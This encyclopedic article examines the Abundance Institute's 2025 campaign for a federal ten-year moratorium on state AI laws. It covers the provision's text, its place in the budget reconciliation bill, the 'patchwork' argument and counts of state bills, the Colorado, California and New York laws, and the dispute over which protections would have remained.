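# The Abundance Institute's campaign for the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

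## The Abundance Institute and the proposal it backed

The Abundance Institute is an American nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, mainly artificial intelligence and energy. In the spring of 2025 it argued for a federal moratorium on state AI laws. House Republicans had put the moratorium into the budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI. Supporters said companies could not sensibly build AI under a "patchwork" of dozens of different state rulebooks. Opponents said Congress would be removing the states' protections without replacing them. The House passed the provision on 22 May, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on 1 July.

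### The organisation and its people

The Abundance Institute was about a year old when the fight began. Its LinkedIn profile gives 2024 as its founding year and Salt Lake City as its headquarters. By March 2024 its staff were filing comments with the federal government on AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Chris Koopman, a lawyer, founded and runs the institute. He was previously executive director of a research centre at Utah State University, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Christopher Koopman*. An undated profile, the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, puts the staff at 12 and says they see the lightly regulated World Wide Web of the 1990s as a model for AI. "We advocate for the businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet," Koopman told the university.

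Neil Chilson, the institute's head of AI policy, made most of the public case for the moratorium. He is a lawyer with a master's degree in computer science, and he spent several years at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. According to *About Neil* (2025), the biography he supplied for a House hearing, he joined the agency in 2014, advised its acting chairman Maureen Ohlhausen and then became its chief technologist. A good part of his case in 2025 was that agencies like the FTC already had the laws they needed to deal with harmful uses of AI.

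Taylor Barkley is the institute's director of public policy. The Beacon Center's page *Taylor Barkley* lists earlier posts at the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Mercatus Center, both free-market research groups, and long experience with technology policy in the states. He and Chilson had both worked at Koopman's old centre in Utah and at Stand Together, a large philanthropic organisation. So although the institute was new, its staff had been arguing against technology regulation together for some time.

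The institute's funders are harder to identify. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) called the institute "tech-backed" but named no donor and gave no amount. The institute's *Abundance Institute* fundraising page asks the public for tax-deductible gifts and also names no donors. The institute's LinkedIn profile lists the executive director of Stand Together Trust among its people, which ties it to organised philanthropy but is evidence of an affiliation, not of a grant. Bloomberg's label may well be right, but readers can't check it from the article, and the fact that Google and Meta wanted the same provision doesn't settle whether tech companies fund the institute.

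### Where the moratorium came from

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state one. Congress often preempts state rules by writing a national one, as it has done for drugs and medical devices, but it can also preempt them without writing a replacement. The moratorium took the second approach. It contained no federal standard for AI and did not require one to follow.

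The idea of a moratorium came from Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that also favoured a moratorium, credits him with proposing it in 2024. He called it a "learning period", in which lawmakers would wait to see what the technology does before regulating it. Thierer (2025) made the case to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 3 April 2025, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The committee approved the moratorium six weeks later.

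That timing shows that the idea had reached the right committee, but not that Thierer drafted the text. Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) reported that Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, credited the language to Representative Jay Obernolte of California and other members of the House's AI task force. The committee's version was also much broader than Thierer's proposal. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium*, his proposal covered only rules that would constrain AI developers, while the Republican text would also have barred nearly all state laws on how people use AI.

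Chilson knew Thierer's work well and had written a paper with him in 2022 against state rules on "algorithmic fairness". But neither Chilson nor the institute appears to have originated or drafted the moratorium.

### What the House text would have done

For ten years from the day the bill became law, the proposal would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* reproduces the operative sentence in full. Because the ban was on enforcement, it would have applied to existing laws, such as the broad AI act that Colorado passed in 2024, as well as future ones.

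The three covered categories were wide. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a question-and-answer guide written by two supporters, set out the definitions:

- An AI model was a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs.
- An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs on AI "in whole or in part".
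- An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, a classification or a recommendation and so replaces human judgement or materially influences it.

On its face, the last definition covers a traditional statistical credit score, which most people would not now call AI. The drafters did not define "regulating". Frazier and Thierer expected that courts would have to decide what it meant, and thought judges might read the ban narrowly where the wording was unclear.

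Under the exceptions, a state could still enforce a law whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline licensing, permits and zoning so that people could adopt AI more easily. It could charge a fee or require a bond if the amount was reasonable, reflected costs, and was the same for comparable systems without AI. It could also enforce substantive requirements, meaning rules on design, performance, data handling, liability and the like, if federal law imposed them or if they applied in the same way to non-AI systems that do a comparable job. This last exception was the one both sides later argued about.

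Supporters described this last exception as protection for generally applicable laws, which cover conduct whether or not anyone uses AI. A ban on deceptive sales practices, for example, applies to both chatbots and salesmen. Frazier and Thierer gave the example of California's general privacy statute. It would still apply to AI companies, but if the state amended it to require impact assessments only from companies using AI, the moratorium could block the amendment. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, lists a carve-out for "generally applicable" laws among the changes lawmakers made during the dispute. The text that Frazier and Thierer described on 3 June did include the equal-treatment test.

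The line was less clear than the privacy example suggests, as another example in the guide shows. Frazier and Thierer advised a state worried about discrimination in lending to avoid a law on "AI-driven" discrimination and instead strengthen its rules for all automated decision-making systems used in lending. But automated decision systems were one of the three things the moratorium would have barred states from regulating. A law that followed this advice might still have been barred unless it also covered lenders that didn't use such systems.

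The ban would have applied only to states and localities. Congress could still have legislated on AI, and federal agencies would have kept their powers.

### Why it was in a budget bill

Most contested bills in the Senate need 60 votes, because the minority can otherwise delay them indefinitely. The main exception is budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill on spending, revenue or the debt limit with limited debate and a simple majority. In 2025 the Republicans had a majority but were well short of 60 seats, so a ten-year ban on state AI laws had little chance as a separate bill but could pass without Democratic votes as part of the reconciliation bill.

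Putting the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill made it subject to the Byrd rule, which lets senators strike provisions that have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one. The Senate's parliamentarian, its adviser on procedure, gives an opinion on each challenge, and 60 senators must vote to keep a provision that fails. Opponents such as the National Conference of State Legislatures said the moratorium was plainly about state authority, not money. Supporters pointed out that it was part of a section that spent $500 million on modernising federal computer systems with AI. Senators later tied it to broadband grants to get it past the rule.

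### The campaign, March to June 2025

The institute's staff were asking for something like the moratorium well before the House text existed. On 14 March 2025, Chilson and his colleague Josh Smith, who leads the institute's energy work, answered the White House's call for ideas on AI policy with *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). They listed conflicting state laws first among the problems they raised. They asked the administration to push for legislation that would preempt restrictive state rules or "explicitly" prohibit some kinds of state AI law. They also wanted the president, without waiting for Congress, to exempt federal contractors from state AI rules that interfered with their work and to back lawsuits arguing that such rules unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce.

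Chilson and Smith proposed that federal departments issue guidance on when a state's AI regulation would cost it federal money from the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing, or the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. The proposal looks prescient because senators tied the moratorium to BEAD in June. This does not establish that the senators got the idea from Chilson and Smith, since withholding grants is a standard way for the federal government to pressure states.

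Chilson then testified in the House on two consecutive days. The second hearing, on 2 April, was about competition in AI and took place before the Judiciary subcommittee that deals with antitrust. Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, told the members that overregulation was the biggest threat to that competition, and closed with six recommendations. The first was that Congress preempt restrictive state AI regulation. The others included limits on the liability of model developers when third parties misuse their models, and a legal "right to compute", which would restrict government's power to limit private use of computing resources. He wanted "a consistent national regulatory landscape", which could as easily describe a federal AI statute as the absence of one. He did not ask for a pause of ten years or any other length.

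Both documents carry a notice that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of the institute. Think tanks routinely use such notices, and this one matters less because the institute was acting in its own name within weeks. The notice is still a reason to describe the April testimony as Chilson's position rather than an official position of the institute.

At a hearing on 8 May, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, asked witnesses whether they might support a moratorium. He later said he would put a ten-year one in a bill of his own. The House committee took up its text on 13 May. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat, called it an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech" and moved to delete it, but lost by 24 votes to 29. The committee approved its part of the bill the next day.

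Opponents organised at once. On 19 May, a coalition of civil-rights, consumer and other groups called the scope of the moratorium "sweeping" in a letter to House leaders, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (Demand Progress, 2025). Chilson posted a rebuttal on 20 May, two days before the House vote, and pointed readers to another letter that he said "we led". If that is accurate, the institute had gone beyond publishing its own opinions and was recruiting others to sign a joint letter.

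On 25 June, with the provision before the Senate, Chilson told Bloomberg that he did not think it was even among the ten most politically controversial things in the bill. "There will be horse-trading," he said. "I think this has a real shot." He had grounds for optimism, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had endorsed the ban that day and Republican leaders in Congress had kept it in the bill for weeks. But the reporters had also found at least four Republican senators with reservations, and the party could lose no more than three votes if the whole bill was to pass. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July.

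The institute also appears under its own name in the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, which has 41 entries. The list is undated but includes Lutnick, so it probably comes from the last week of June. The other entries are varied and include Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Cato Institute and the Meat Institute. The list shows who supported the proposal but not how much work each supporter did.

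Barkley is less visible in these months. His signed contribution, *AI Regulation's State-by-State Chaos Shows the Need for Federal Leadership* (Longe and Barkley, 2025), is dated 2 July, the day after the Senate voted.

### Advocacy and registered lobbying

The institute lobbied for the moratorium in the everyday sense of the word, but the legal sense is narrower. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, lobbying contacts do not include testimony to a congressional committee, articles and speeches addressed to the public, or comments that answer a published government request. These exceptions cover the March comment, the April testimony, the May post and the interview with Bloomberg. The letter that Chilson said the institute led is the one item that might count, if its signatories sent it to members of Congress.

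Even then, the institute might not have had to file anything. ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, says in its lobbying database that federal lobbying below a set quarterly amount need not be disclosed. In 2025 that amount was $16,000 for groups with lobbyists on staff and $3,500 for hired lobbyists. No federal filing that names the institute has surfaced, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because an affiliated group could file under a different name. The record supports saying that the institute "advocated" for the proposal.

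The record is clearer in California, where legislative committees log the positions organisations submit. CalMatters' *Abundance Institute* lists the institute as opposing AB 1018, a bill on automated decision systems, and SB 813, which dealt with independent organisations that would verify AI. The institute opposed these bills while it was also asking Congress for a moratorium on state AI laws.

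## The argument that differing state laws threaten AI development

The institute's case for the moratorium was mainly an argument about competition. In his April testimony, Chilson described the AI industry as already crowded. One survey listed 2,011 companies, 578 of them new since the previous year, and the leading cloud provider held only about 30 per cent of its market. He feared that regulation would shut out newcomers. President Trump had already revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, so Chilson thought that within the United States this danger came mainly from the states.

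### The case in the institute's own terms

Chilson told the subcommittee that state legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills since January, with a wide and "sometimes conflicting" range of requirements, though he did not name two bills that conflicted. He granted that some were helpful but called others onerous and extraterritorial, meaning that they would bind companies far outside the state that passed them.

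To comply with a rule, a company has to pay lawyers, keep records and adapt its software, and much of that expense is the same whether it has a hundred customers or a hundred million. Chilson concluded that complex and conflicting rules create costs "that only the largest players can afford". He also cited the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often use political influence to shape regulation to keep competitors out. Stigler's point concerns who writes the rules rather than the cost of compliance, and it applies to Congress as much as to a state legislature.

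A large state can also set policy for the whole country. Longe and Barkley gave the example of California's SB 1047, a bill to reduce extreme risks from AI systems by regulating their developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. They wrote that because most major AI companies have their headquarters in California, one state would have dictated terms to the other 49. Chilson made a similar point in *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, published in Reason. He compared state laws to laboratory experiments that stop being experiments "once the fumes escape the hood", and said a set of Californian rules on automated decision-making would make companies re-engineer products they sell nationwide.

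The argument that companies will follow California's rule everywhere is hard to square with the argument that state laws impose conflicting duties. If companies do follow California's rule everywhere, they face one rule instead of fifty, and the complaint is that Californians chose it. Both complaints can be true of different laws, but the same law can't easily be evidence for both.

The argument also relies on two precedents, state privacy law and 1990s internet policy. Longe and Barkley wrote that companies spend billions of dollars on conflicting state privacy rules, but they gave no source for the figure. Exformation's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), an article in favour of the moratorium, counts 19 state privacy laws and quotes an unnamed technology executive who doubted that their company could ever be "technically compliant" with them. Longe and Barkley offered the Clinton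 administration's internet policy as a better model because it called for consistent principles across state and national borders. They credited that light federal approach with making America the leader in digital technology.

The law professor Neil Richards (2025), who testified against preemption to a House subcommittee that September, tells the history differently. States required websites to publish privacy policies and companies to notify customers of data breaches, and he argues that such laws made people willing to enter their credit card numbers online. Most of the laws he lists came after the 1990s, so they don't contradict the institute's account of that decade, but the industry grew enormously while they were in force, which makes it harder to argue that it needed uniform rules to keep growing. Neither side separates the effect of the law from the other causes of the internet's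 success.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers help show which parts of the argument depend on conflict between rules. Suppose a small firm has revenue of $2 million a year, a large firm has $2 billion, and complying with one AI rule costs either firm $50,000 a year. Now suppose ten states pass rules. If the rules are compatible, one compliance programme satisfies all ten, and each state after the first adds $5,000 for local legal advice and paperwork. If no version of the product can satisfy more than one state's rule, the firm has to pay the full $50,000 ten times.

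| Illustrative case | Yearly cost to either firm | Share of small firm's revenue | Share of large firm's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | $50,000 | 2.5% | 0.0025% |
| Ten compatible rules | $95,000 | 4.75% | 0.00475% |
| Ten conflicting rules | $500,000 | 25% | 0.025% |

The small firm's burden is a thousand times heavier in every row, including the row with a single rule. The advantage to incumbents therefore comes from the fixed cost, and one federal AI law would also give them that advantage. The General Data Protection Regulation, a single law for the whole EU, is a real example. Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, notes that EU lawmakers were preparing to pare it back after evidence that its bureaucracy was overwhelming smaller firms.

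In this example, the number of rules alone adds only $45,000. The jump to $500,000 happens only when the rules actually conflict. If they differ only in strictness, a firm can build one product that meets the strictest rule and sell it everywhere, though this may be expensive.

The example leaves out two things that would narrow the gap between the firms. Large companies usually have more products to check, which raises their costs, and some legislators exempt small firms.

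### How many bills, and how many laws

The two sides used very different counts of state AI legislation in 2025. Longe and Barkley put the number of bills at more than 1,000, from 45 states. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which opposed the moratorium, counted about 550 bills in at least 45 states in a press release of 14 May (NCSL, 2025). A month later, Field (2025) reported in the Verge article *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* that, by NCSL's count, states had adopted or enacted just over 75 measures.

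Chilson's figure of 900 came from MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients. MultiState later published *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), with totals for most of the year. The *State AI Legislation Report* (2025) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, contains a much shorter list of bills that could affect private companies.

| Count | Date in 2025 | Bills introduced | Adopted or enacted |
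|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, cited by Chilson | 2 April | more than 900 | not given |
| NCSL | 14 May | about 550 | not given |
| Field, citing NCSL for enactments | 11 June | more than 1,000 | just over 75 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | July | 210 | at least 16 |
| MultiState, in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* | 21 November | 1,136 | 136 |

Part of the difference is timing, since legislators kept introducing bills after April and governors signed many in June. According to Built In, a technology news site, NCSL's count of new laws had passed 100 by midyear.

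NCSL counted far fewer bills in May than MultiState had already counted in April, apparently because the trackers defined an AI bill differently. MultiState combines the interests of hundreds of clients, so its total includes bills on study committees, education budgets, self-driving cars and facial recognition. It even includes bills for a "right to compute", which Chilson wanted Congress to pass. MultiState also counts companion bills separately when legislators introduce the same measure in both chambers.

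The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), by contrast, leaves out bills that mention AI only in passing, updates to criminal statutes, and bills on subjects such as elections and farming. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports that researchers at the school found nearly 400 bills unrelated to AI among the 1,500 in NCSL's own database.

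"More than 1,000 bills" was a fair description of one broad count, but a poor measure of the duties companies faced. About 12 per cent of the bills in MultiState's final count became law. Chilson, however, told the subcommittee that even the threat of regulation hampers new companies. That is plausible for a bill like SB 1047, which reached the governor's desk, but much less so for hundreds of bills that never left committee.

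### What the laws required

MultiState found that 110 of the 136 laws in *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, or 81 per cent, placed no mandate on private developers or deployers (businesses that use an AI system in their work). Of those 110, 65 dealt with deepfakes, 19 placed mandates only on government bodies, and 26 took other steps, such as setting up a study group. Of the 26 laws that did bind private companies, MultiState classed only five as broad. The rest covered matters such as therapy chatbots, decisions on health insurance claims and customer service at food delivery companies.

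Lichfield thought a moratorium on rules for developers was defensible, but saw no reason to stop states regulating how people use AI. He compared the distinction to the difference between telling Ford what cars to build and telling drivers how fast to go. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Field that the existing laws were "very far from a patchwork" and amounted to a list of targeted rules.

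Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, tested the patchwork claim in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* by comparing AI with earlier technologies. They concluded that the feared chaos of conflicting rules "has not materialized". However, developing large models is a national business with high fixed costs, which is where uniform rules help most, and they thought pending bills in several states could still produce overlapping duties. They also thought Congress could step in quickly if a state went too far. In 2016, for instance, Congress displaced Vermont's labelling law for genetically modified food within a month of the law taking effect, and put a weaker federal standard in its place.

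Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that overriding a single outlier state makes sense when its rule is badly designed and likely to become the national standard. California's SB 1047 never became law, so it is evidence only that such a rule was possible, though Barkley could fairly reply that the bill needed only the governor's signature.

Longe and Barkley asked why state officials who could organise against preemption could not cooperate on AI rules. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, said in Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025) that state lawmakers had worked together to keep their laws somewhat uniform. But he agreed that a patchwork was not a great long-term outcome.

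A blunter objection is that companies routinely comply with varying rules. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, point to cars, toys, food and drugs, and to AI companies that already comply with stricter European law. This argument is good for a company like Google but not for a firm with ten employees. The examples also only partly support it, because Congress overrode state rules on car emissions in 1967, except California's, and later overrode state rules on food labels. Jutta Williams, who has worked on compliance for 25 years, including at Google and Meta, told Field that fragmented regulation produces cost, confusion and "no progress".

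### Colorado's law

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the institute's strongest example of a broad law that a state had enacted. It covered AI used in "consequential" decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Developers would have had to document their systems and take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Chilson, whom Exformation quotes, mocked the law for stating that AI does not include calculators or spellcheckers unless they weigh heavily in one of those decisions.

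He got the detail slightly wrong. That clause in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) excludes calculators from the category of "high-risk" AI systems, not from AI altogether. But his complaint about clarity still holds. If legislators feel they have to exempt calculators, and do so only conditionally, companies have reason to wonder what else the law covers.

Colorado's leaders had doubts too. Governor Jared Polis, who signed the law, backed the federal moratorium in 2025, and the legislature delayed the start date to 30 June 2026. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the new law drops the mandatory risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, and focuses on telling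 people when an automated system has contributed to a decision against them. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

As of early December 2026, neither version has taken effect. The institute can argue that Colorado's government came to agree with it about the 2024 law, but only after leaving companies uncertain for two years. Its opponents can reply that the state replaced a bad law before it took effect, without Congress having to preempt it. Other states were also slow to copy the 2024 law. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas legislators cut theirs down heavily before passing it.

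### Two sets of rules that really do differ

A better test of the patchwork argument begins on 1 January 2027, when California's and Colorado's rules on automated decision-making are both due to start. Chilson criticised the Californian rules in Reason. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two regimes in detail.

California's and Colorado's rules both cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but they define an automated decision differently. California's apply when a system makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement. Colorado's require only that the system's output materially influence the decision. California exempts businesses below certain thresholds, including one of roughly $28 million in yearly revenue, while Colorado has no exemption for size.

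A small lender might have $5 million in revenue and a few thousand customers, and not sell personal data. If a loan officer there weighs an automated score against the rest of the file and makes the decision, California's rules don't apply, both because the lender is too small and because a person decides. Colorado's law does apply if the score affects the outcome for a customer in that state.

A large lender that relies on the score alone must comply with both states' rules. It must give Californians a detailed notice beforehand and either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. It must give Coloradans a shorter notice beforehand and a fuller explanation if the decision goes against them. None of these duties appears to forbid what another requires, so the lender could meet all of them for everyone. That puts it near the middle row of the worked example. Its lawyers still have to analyse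 two sets of definitions, but that costs much less than running two incompatible systems.

### Attempts to measure the cost

Nobody appears to have measured what differing state AI laws have cost companies or how much investment they have prevented. ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group that wanted to delay further state laws, conceded that their full financial impact "remains unclear".

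The largest published estimates come from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that supports preemption. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) cite a projection that Colorado's 2024 law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. They also model the same requirements nationwide. If the requirements slowed small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17 per cent, the country could lose 92,000 jobs. If they lowered productivity by 1 per cent, the loss could reach 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP.

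These forecasts concern a law that never took effect, and the larger one depends heavily on the assumed fall in productivity. They also assume one strict law applied to all fifty states, so a federal statute with the same contents would produce the same losses. The estimates may be a reason to avoid strict rules, but they can't support the patchwork argument that varied rules are worse than uniform ones.

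Crenshaw and Richards also report that California's new rules will cost the state's small businesses nearly $16,000 a year each. That figure includes new privacy and cybersecurity requirements as well as the rules on automated decisions, so it doesn't isolate the cost of AI regulation. Their example of an affected business is a local coffee shop, which would normally fall well below California's thresholds. In the Chamber's survey, 65 per cent of small businesses said they were concerned about costs from conflicting state and local AI laws, and a third said they would scale back their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's and California's. The survey is better evidence that businesses are worried than that the laws are costly, although worry can also discourage investment.

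Official figures for Colorado are missing as well. In late October 2026, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state's Department of Law had still published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses.

Chilson testified that investors put $131.5 billion of venture capital into AI startups in 2024. MultiState counted 99 new state AI laws that year. His figure is awkward for his own side, because state legislation was clearly not stopping investment. But most of those laws required little of developers, and the figure doesn't measure how much more investors would have spent without them.

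### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two newer laws directly regulate the development of advanced models, which is what the institute feared most. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on large developers of the most capable models. Each must publish a framework describing how it accounts for national and international safety standards, and must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

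Experience under SB 53 can show whether large companies can meet one state's disclosure rules and what compliance costs them. It can't test the claim about small firms, because those rules don't apply to them. It also can't show what happens when state laws conflict, since people in every state can read the same published framework. If a leading company keeps releasing models under SB 53, that is some evidence that this law is bearable, but not that a stricter one like SB 1047 would have been.

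New York has enacted the RAISE Act, but AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, gives its start date as 1 January 2027, so developers have not yet had to comply with it. When it was still a bill, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Reason that it would create "redundant and potentially contradictory requirements", and singled out its reasonableness standards and five-year record-keeping. Contradictory requirements would be the first good evidence for the institute's claim about model development, while redundant ones would mean some extra paperwork for large developers. No one will be able to tell which they face until developers have complied with both laws for a while.

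## The dispute over what protections would have remained

The two sides gave almost opposite accounts of what protections people would lose if states stopped enforcing their AI laws. The coalition led by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, told House leaders on 19 May 2025 that the moratorium was a "total immunity provision" for AI companies. Chilson replied the next day that civil rights law, privacy law and many other safeguards would be completely unaffected.

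### Removing state rules without a federal replacement

The opponents' best argument was that Congress would remove state protections without replacing them. More than 140 organisations joined the letter, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025). They wrote that Congress had been unable to pass comprehensive AI protections, while two-thirds of the states had considered laws to fill the gaps. A ten-year ban would therefore have stopped the only legislatures doing much to regulate AI.

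Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, wrote that an AI consumer protection bill had support from both parties in the Senate but had not left committee after years of discussion. *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) contains her comment and seven others, gathered the day after the House vote. She also quoted a letter from 40 state attorneys general of both parties, who called the moratorium "neither respectful to states nor responsible public policy". Attorneys general enforce state consumer law, so they had an interest in keeping their powers, but they also knew better than most which laws they relied on.

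O'Donoghue (2025) argued in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* that the proposal had little historical precedent. She noted that even the tobacco companies accepted that they would need federal warning labels when they asked Congress in 1965 to override state rules on smoking.

Frazier and Thierer, who supported the moratorium, cited two precedents. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 overrode state rules that kept companies out of the telephone business, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from singling out online commerce for tax. They wrote that Congress had not created a new regime in either case to replace what it had removed. But as O'Donoghue pointed out, the 1998 act dealt with one narrow question and at first lasted three years. Telephone companies, unlike AI companies, also already had a federal regulator when the 1996 act passed.

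The objection also had a constitutional version. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from legalising sports betting, because the law gave orders to the states without regulating any private person. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) argues that the House text had the same defect. It argues that Congress can stop states from regulating air fares because it did so within a federal scheme that gave airlines a right to set their own. No court tested the argument. It would have had less force against the Senate's version, which relied on conditions attached to broadband money.

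The "total immunity" claim was much weaker. The coalition wrote that a company could deliberately design an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm and be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". But in the next sentence it complained that regulators would lack the information to enforce "laws of general applicability, such as tort or antidiscrimination law", which makes sense only if those laws would still apply.

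The complaint about information is the better argument. Suppose an employer's software rejects a job applicant because of her race. Ordinary discrimination law gives her a claim, but she has to suspect discrimination before she can bring it. A state law that makes employers disclose their use of such software would help her find out. Without that law, she would still have the claim but might never bring it. Demand Progress (2025) nevertheless repeated the "total immunity" argument in a version of the letter for the Senate, and extended it to companies that merely use harmful AI.

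### Chilson's rebuttal

Chilson argued first that tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), civil rights law and consumer protection law would still apply. A company that deliberately built an algorithm to cause foreseeable harm would probably face civil liability in most states, and possibly criminal liability. Lichfield, who disagreed with him about the moratorium overall, accepted that the coalition's claim was exaggerated.

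Some practical evidence supports Chilson's view. Jake Karr, a technology lawyer at New York University who called the moratorium "a bad law", told Hendrix that people had already had some success bringing long-standing state claims against the facial recognition company Clearview AI and the chatbot company Character.AI. The coalition's footnotes also support Chilson. In them, the coalition listed Massachusetts among the states whose attorneys general were interested in enforcement that it said the moratorium would bar, and cited an advisory from that state's attorney general. Frazier and Thierer quoted a Massachusetts advisory for the opposite purpose, because in it the attorney general wrote that existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to AI.

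Chilson also conceded that the moratorium might affect some rules requiring companies to tell customers they are talking to an AI. He wrote that a state could keep such a rule by extending it to all similar systems, whether or not they used AI.

His third point concerned deepfakes. The coalition had mentioned the thousands of women and girls victimised by sexual deepfakes. Chilson answered that the moratorium did not affect the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets intimate images published without consent and which President Trump signed on the day of the coalition's letter. He was right, because the moratorium bound only states and localities. The act is also a fair counterexample to the claim that Congress never acts. But, as O'Donoghue noted, states had acted first on deepfake pornography, and the moratorium would have stopped them from acting first on the next problem unless their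 laws fitted an exception.

### The medical study

Finally, Chilson accused the coalition of misreading a medical study. The coalition had written of "many documented cases" of AI programs making healthcare decisions that led to "adverse and biased outcomes". In a footnote, it cited Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), a news report on an experiment that Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues described in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023).

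Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely each of three causes was. On their own, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when an explanation came with them. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. With predictions from these models, the clinicians' accuracy was 11.3 points lower than without AI.

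Chilson was right about the footnote. The clinicians made the decisions, the researchers deliberately introduced the bias, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. His remark that the study did not involve real patients needs a small qualification. The cases used real clinical X-rays, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

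The experiment does support a different worry, that clinicians follow a bad model when they have one. Showing doctors heat maps to explain the biased model's reasoning recovered only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. That result is slightly awkward for a coalition that put so much weight on transparency, although the coalition had in mind disclosure to regulators, not explanations for doctors.

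### Three laws under the House exemption

Chilson thought the moratorium would be easy to apply. He told Hendrix that the question was whether a law singles out AI, and he expected only "some edge cases". Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union disagreed in the same collection. He argued that a law can regulate something without singling it out, as a speed limit regulates lorries without mentioning them. On that reading, the ban also covered general laws, which would survive only if the exemption protected them.

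Venzke also noted a drafting problem in how the House had joined the exemption's conditions with "and", which meant that a law might have to meet all of them. One condition was that the law remove obstacles to AI or streamline procedures, which hardly any consumer protection law does. A judge would have had reasons to resist this reading, since supporters had plainly promised to spare general laws and courts often presume that Congress does not displace ordinary state powers unless it makes that clear. But the House had left the "and" in place when it revised the provision.

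An ordinary fraud statute is the clearest example of a law that would have survived the moratorium. If a company uses a chatbot to sell worthless investments, a ban on obtaining money by deception applies just as it would if the company used a salesman or a printed brochure. The House text also had a separate exception for laws with criminal penalties, so a criminal fraud statute would have survived even on Venzke's reading. A civil consumer protection statute would have depended on the general exemption.

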